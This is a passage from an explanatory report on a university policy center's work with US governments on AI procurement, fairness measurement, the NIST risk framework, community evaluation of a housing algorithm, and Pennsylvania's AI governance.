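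### The clause beside the 2024 proposals

The researchers wanted vendors to report any new AI feature. If a word processor gains a chatbot, an agency needs to know even when the chatbot works well. GSA's clause instead gives a contractor seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens the model's safeguards or makes its output worse. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post on what private buyers could borrow from the clause, points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may get no advance warning.

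The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time, but the researchers had wanted a further guarantee that the rest of the product would keep working.

On service contracts, GSA moved away from what the researchers had proposed. The March draft would have required contractors to identify the AI systems they used on a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The final clause leaves out AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. If a federal agency paid a company to grade road conditions, the clause would probably not require the company to disclose that a model had produced the grades. The clause would not cover the model at all if it was not an LLM.

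The overlap is greatest on testing. Zava describes a right for agencies to run their own automated tests on the system their employees use. Before replacing a model, a contractor must also make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. An agency could use that time to check whether an updated translation tool still handled a local dialect. But these tests come after the purchase, and the researchers wanted trials before it. The agency also isn't guaranteed a side-by-side trial, since the contractor only has to make reasonable efforts to provide one. When another company controls the underlying model, the contractor's main duties are to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the replacement.

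An agency also needs good test questions to make use of those 30 days. The public benchmarks the researchers proposed would supply some, but a contract clause cannot create them. The agency also has to deal with early impact assessments and limits on lowest-price selection itself, before it chooses a contractor, so their absence from accounts of the clause doesn't show that GSA rejected them.

GSA's AI contract clause does little about AI acquired outside formal purchasing. In contracts that include it, the clause overrides conflicting "click-wrap" terms, which users accept by clicking a button, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). When an employee signs up for a free tool, there is no government contract to override those terms.

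The similarities do not show that the 2024 comment influenced GSA. The Carnegie Mellon and Pittsburgh researchers sent their proposals to OMB, not GSA, more than two years before the final clause, and GSA received more than 75 comments in the summer of 2026 alone. Will notes that one definition in the clause resembles a suggestion by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, but that does not establish where GSA got the wording either.

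The researchers had hoped that federal requirements would help cities indirectly, because a vendor that has to write a notice for a federal agency can send the same notice to its other customers. Under the GSA clause, a city might receive a warning that a model had become less accurate. But the clause does not require vendors to send cities anything, so a city would have to ask for the notices in its own contract.

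## How has the center worked with agencies on fairness and oversight?

People usually call a public algorithm unfair when it serves some groups of residents much worse than others without good reason. An agency can measure the gap between groups, but it has to decide for itself what counts as a good reason.

### A detector that finds nine potholes in ten

The 2025 guide for local governments imagined a pothole detector, and this example adds invented numbers to it. A city has 1,000 potholes, with 900 in Hillside, where most roads are new asphalt, and 100 in Riverside, where many streets are old brick. The vendor correctly reports that its detector finds 90% of the city's potholes.

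| Neighborhood (invented figures) | Potholes | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Riverside | 100 | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| Whole city | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Riverside's problem doesn't show in the average because Hillside has nine times as many potholes. Riverside has a tenth of the city's potholes but more than half of those the detector misses. If crews repair only what the detector reports, most of Riverside's potholes will go unrepaired.

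The vendor could even claim that the detector is equally reliable in both places. Suppose it also raises 95 false alarms in Hillside and 5 in Riverside. In each neighborhood, 90% of its reports are real potholes (855 of 950, and 45 of 50). That figure matters to a crew deciding whether a trip is worthwhile, but residents waiting for repairs care more about the share of potholes the detector finds.

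Before buying, the city could require the detector to find at least 85% of the potholes in every neighborhood. This product would fail that test, though it would pass a citywide minimum of 85%. After buying, the city could ask the vendor to retrain the model on photographs of brick streets, or keep sending inspectors to Riverside.

It could also make the detector more sensitive there. Suppose the detector then finds 80 of Riverside's 100 potholes but raises 120 false alarms. Only 40% of its reports are correct, and crews waste 120 trips. A city might accept that many false alarms about potholes, but it should be much slower to accept them from a model that flags families for investigation.

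To calculate any of these figures, someone has to count the actual potholes, perhaps by inspecting a random sample of streets. If the city relied on residents' complaints instead, a neighborhood where few people complain would seem to have few missed potholes.

### Trying out the NIST framework

In July 2023 the center's Responsible AI Initiative and NIST held a two-day workshop at Carnegie Mellon on using the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had published that January. Ghani, Forlizzi and Heidari were among the organizers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk*.

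The framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For the pothole detector, mapping the risk would include noticing that road surfaces differ between neighborhoods. Staff would measure the risk by counting missed potholes in each neighborhood, and manage it by retraining the model or sending inspectors. Governing covers the standards and practices behind the other three, such as deciding who has to repeat the count every year.

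Participants spent the first day on possible uses of the framework in local government, finance, healthcare, labor and nonprofits, and the second on AI governance and deployment. That November the center published a white paper on the event, *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*, which affiliated faculty and staff wrote in coordination with NIST.

One case came from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Its Department of Human Services used a model to help allocate 800 beds among close to one thousand homeless people. The model had relied on what people reported about themselves and on an outdated data system that staff struggled to use. In 2020 the department began a new approach that used more advanced data, had outside evaluators review fairness, and kept a role for staff. The white paper presents the reviews and the staff's role as examples of the Govern function, but does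 not report what the reviewers found.

The city planning case closely resembles the case of the AI-generated street grades. The developers of a road repair tool that tended to favor the wealthiest neighborhoods would not share their code. The white paper recommends using the framework while developing such tools, but a city that buys a finished product cannot do this itself.

Another example involved a vendor that trims police body camera footage to save storage space. If the vendor uses AI, someone has to check that it isn't deleting events that should stay in the record.

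The white paper concludes that developers should evaluate AI in the social setting where people will use it, that governments should write procurement guidelines for AI, that more of the people affected should take part, and that workers and the public need better training. The Block Center suggested that agencies require proof of risk management even when they buy off-the-shelf products. It offered the vetting process of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, as a possible model.

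The city interviews, which began a month after the white paper came out, contradicted an assumption behind that advice. The assumption was that a government must meet robust requirements before it buys anything, so procurement would already serve as a checkpoint. The center had promised seed money for research ideas from the workshop, and its grants for work on the framework included one to Heidari for the interviews. The white paper names no agency that changed its practices because of the workshop.

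### Does the model predict the right thing?

Testing a finished model for fairness can be too late if the model predicts the wrong thing. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) argues that agencies should first ask whether a model is valid, meaning that it predicts what they think it predicts. The Block Center, the National Science Foundation and PwC helped fund the work.

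Judges deciding whether to release a defendant, for example, may want to know who will commit another crime, but the available data show only who was arrested again. Racial disparities in arrests exist even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates, so a model that predicts arrests accurately may still predict crime poorly. Giving each racial group the same error rate would not solve this, because the errors would still be measured against arrests.

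The data can also leave out many of the people the model will be used to assess. A lender, for example, can see whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. Earlier research by Coston and others found that gaps in a lending model's predictions looked considerably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

Child welfare poses a harder problem, because the agency's own decisions change the outcomes in its records. A hotline worker decides whether to investigate a report. If an investigation brings a family help and the child stays safe, the agency records a good outcome. A model trained on these records without adjusting for that help could rate similar families as low risk, and the agency might then stop investigating the families most likely to benefit.

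An imperfect substitute for the real outcome can still be useful. Allegheny County's child welfare tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Researchers found that its scores also identified children at higher risk of later emergency visits or hospital stays for injuries, and argued that this made removal a reasonable stand-in for harm. Coston and colleagues accept this kind of check as one of several forms of evidence.

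They propose that staff first imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future. For the hotline, the question might be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Staff then compare that question with what their records contain. The records may show whether someone called the hotline about the child again, but people are more likely to report poor families and families of color, whatever the true risk.

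Coston and colleagues prefer open questions to a checklist of steps to finish before release, because such a checklist assumes that the agency will release the model. They only sketched their protocol and left the detailed questions for later work with practitioners. They also concede that some mismatch is unavoidable, since every model learns from the past. An agency using their questions would still have to decide how much mismatch to accept.

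### Questions to ask before building

The same five researchers worked with agencies on a fuller set of questions, which they published in *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024). The funders they name include the National Science Foundation, UL Research Institutes and a PwC-sponsored center at Carnegie Mellon, but not the Block Center. The Block Center is connected to the work through Heidari, one of the researchers.

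The team contacted 19 state and local agencies with human services departments, and four agreed to take part. Between November 2022 and June 2023, the researchers worked with seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates. To find enough frontline workers, they also recruited social work students with experience in public agencies.

Each participant suggested questions before seeing those from earlier sessions, so that the existing list would not influence them. The researchers merged the suggestions and showed the growing list to the next person for comment. This produced 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal issues, 18 on data and modeling, and 24 on how the agency would run and monitor the tool.

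One question is what new problems a tool would create elsewhere if it worked perfectly. Another is whether staff can agree on a definition of fairness. For the pothole detector, staff would have to choose between the share of potholes found and the share of reports that are correct, ideally before a vendor showed them the more favorable figure.

An AI developer at one agency gave a good example of why such discussions should come early. Agency leaders had asked for a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected it. The developer's team tried to talk them out of it, because the model would have produced many false alarms and more referrals than investigators could handle.

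In the process Kawakami and colleagues propose, a facilitator chooses a topic and invites the relevant staff to a workshop. The group discusses a shortened list of questions (for instance, 19 of the 52 on goals) and writes a report with its recommendation and the main arguments against it. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments from residents. The researchers had planned to require consensus but dropped this after participants called it impractical. Some frontline workers wanted to meet separately first because raising concerns in front of everyone could be daunting.

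The guidebook also covers adopting an algorithm that someone else has built. Staff can discuss their goals without a vendor, but they need the vendor to answer many of the data questions. An agency could put those questions in its request for proposals.

The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook after the study, so Kawakami and colleagues had no results on whether it leads agencies to drop bad ideas or how much staff time it takes. Their interviews are better evidence that agency staff wanted these discussions than that the discussions improve decisions.

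### A housing algorithm, seen from below

In 2023, Hong Shen of Carnegie Mellon and colleagues started a project with seed funding from the center to help communities evaluate AI in social services, according to the Block Center's *CommunityAI*. The project's main product is a set of cards that explain how such systems go wrong.

In *AI Failure Cards*, Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) tried the cards with people who knew a housing algorithm firsthand. The Block Center was one of several funders. The researchers do not name the county that uses the algorithm, but they all live there and most work at universities in Pittsburgh, so it is probably Allegheny County. That county's housing model had been a case at the NIST workshop.

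The algorithm scores homeless applicants by estimating their chances of three outcomes over the next 12 months if they remain without housing: more than four emergency room visits, at least one Medicaid-funded stay in a mental health facility, and at least one jail booking. The score determines their place on a waiting list. Staff can sometimes use an alternative assessment based on applicants' own answers, but the county generally discourages it.

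Two local service providers helped the researchers collect 45 accounts of people the algorithm had harmed. The team sorted these into seven kinds of failure. Many homeless participants had difficulty reading, so the team turned each into a four-panel comic. Other cards explained the algorithm and suggested possible remedies.

Twenty-two people took part: eleven who had experienced homelessness, eight frontline workers and service providers, and three policy advocates. The researchers met each group separately so that participants could speak freely, and paid each person $60.

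One participant who had been homeless said many people in that situation avoid emergency rooms because of the cost. Since the algorithm uses emergency visits to predict need, someone who stays away can look less vulnerable than someone who goes. Others distrusted psychiatric hospitals after traumatic experiences there. A man who had come from another county said the algorithm had misjudged him because the local county had no records on him. Coston and colleagues had warned about these kinds of mismatch, and people affected by the system could explain how they arise.

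Frontline workers had found ways around the algorithm. They rephrased intake questions so that applicants felt able to mention abuse, raised doubtful scores at the county's case conferences, and sent people with low scores to other services. A small group had written its own assessment form. One worker proposed counting street medical teams' visits the same way as hospital visits, since those teams already keep records. An advocate suggested requiring audits or impact assessments when a government buys such a tool.

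Some participants objected to the whole approach. One argued that the money should go to more shelters and staff. A fairer ranking would change who gets a bed without increasing the number of beds.

Based on what participants said in the workshops, Tang and colleagues concluded that the cards improved participants' understanding and drew out practical ideas. They did not test participants' knowledge before and after, or compare the cards with a simple explanation. They also chose the seven failures in advance, so the study cannot show which are most common. The researchers worked independently of the county, acknowledged that they had little power to change the algorithm, and reported no changes to it.

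The Block Center reports that social work students at the University of Pittsburgh are now learning the project's methods, and that Shen's team received more funding from the National Science Foundation. The team also worked with a New Jersey mental health nonprofit to develop PeerCoPilot, a chatbot for support workers that helps them plan with clients and check clients' eligibility for benefits. Other organizations have thus found the approach worth trying, but the center gives no figures on whether clients received better help.

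### Advising Pennsylvania

The center's most direct work with a government began in September 2023, when Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order on generative AI in state agencies. The order created a board to guide the state's use of the technology. The state also announced an agreement for the Block Center to advise the board.

The Block Center reports that it held workshops for board members on basic AI concepts, privacy and security, and governing AI through procurement. Its team also met monthly with the state's director of emerging technologies. Heinz College students compared Pennsylvania's goals for generative AI with those of neighboring states and made a tool to help officials define a problem and find a suitable AI solution.

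The center also proposed an "AI Readiness Toolkit" that would collect tools developed at Carnegie Mellon, with a trial on two or three state problems. There is no sign that it published the toolkit, although an internal version may exist. It also proposed an annual index of AI in all 50 state governments and a conference in Harrisburg. The state and the university held a conference in Pittsburgh in 2025, where they announced a broader advising agreement. StateScoop reported that this agreement covers AI policy, risk assessments and governance, and builds on the earlier one with the Block Center.

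The center describes this work mainly by listing activities. Under "Impact" it lists aims, such as more efficient services and responsible use of AI, but gives no example of a decision the board made differently. The procurement workshop could have had visible effects, such as a new contract clause or a rejected product. Officials may also have used the advice in ways nobody recorded.

Pennsylvania ran its own trial of ChatGPT and has published the results. The governor's technology office started the trial and state researchers analyzed the feedback, according to what the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2025) told the National Association of State Chief Information Officers. Carnegie Mellon and OpenAI were outside collaborators. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2025) thanked the Block Center in its report on the pilot.

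The 175 participants saved an average of 95 minutes a day when using the tool, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University*. The state surveyed employees during the pilot, so the figure probably reflects their own estimates, which could be too high. It also doesn't measure whether the work was accurate or whether residents were treated more fairly.

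The state has since given many more employees access. *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* (Nihill, 2026) reports that the program grew in April 2026 to 3,000 employees using generative AI, with 6,500 more in training. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Timeline of AI Milestones* reports only that over 3,000 had completed the training they need before they can start using the tools.

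Nihill also describes an AI tool that checks documents for food assistance applications and flags blurry or incorrect ones before people submit them. The state could test this tool by comparing how often it wrongly flags documents from different groups of applicants. Average time savings would not reveal differences in these error rates.

### State AI officers lack staff and authority

Someone in government has to run these tests and act on the results. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) summarized a survey of AI leadership in 33 states and territories that NASCIO published in November 2026. In the survey, 97% of respondents said their states had AI policies or guidance, and 83% had a process for agencies to submit proposed AI uses for review. About three-quarters used the NIST framework, more than used any other framework.

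Although 72% of the officers had jurisdiction over all executive agencies, only 44% could set statewide AI policies and standards on their own, and another 16% shared that power. Just over half could enforce the policies. Three-quarters named understaffing among their biggest challenges, and 56% said their states had no dedicated AI budget.

The officers were describing their own jobs and may have had an interest in asking for more money and authority. NASCIO, which represents state technology chiefs, recommends giving them full authority over AI standards. But the officers' answers fit the city interviews, where some reviewers also lacked the power to enforce their standards.

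The staff shortage also limits what a state can do with the NIST framework. An agency can easily adopt it in a policy document, but employees need time to measure a model's errors for each group, and frontline workers have to leave their cases to attend a planning workshop. In addition, 76% of the officers were the first in their state to hold the job in its current form.
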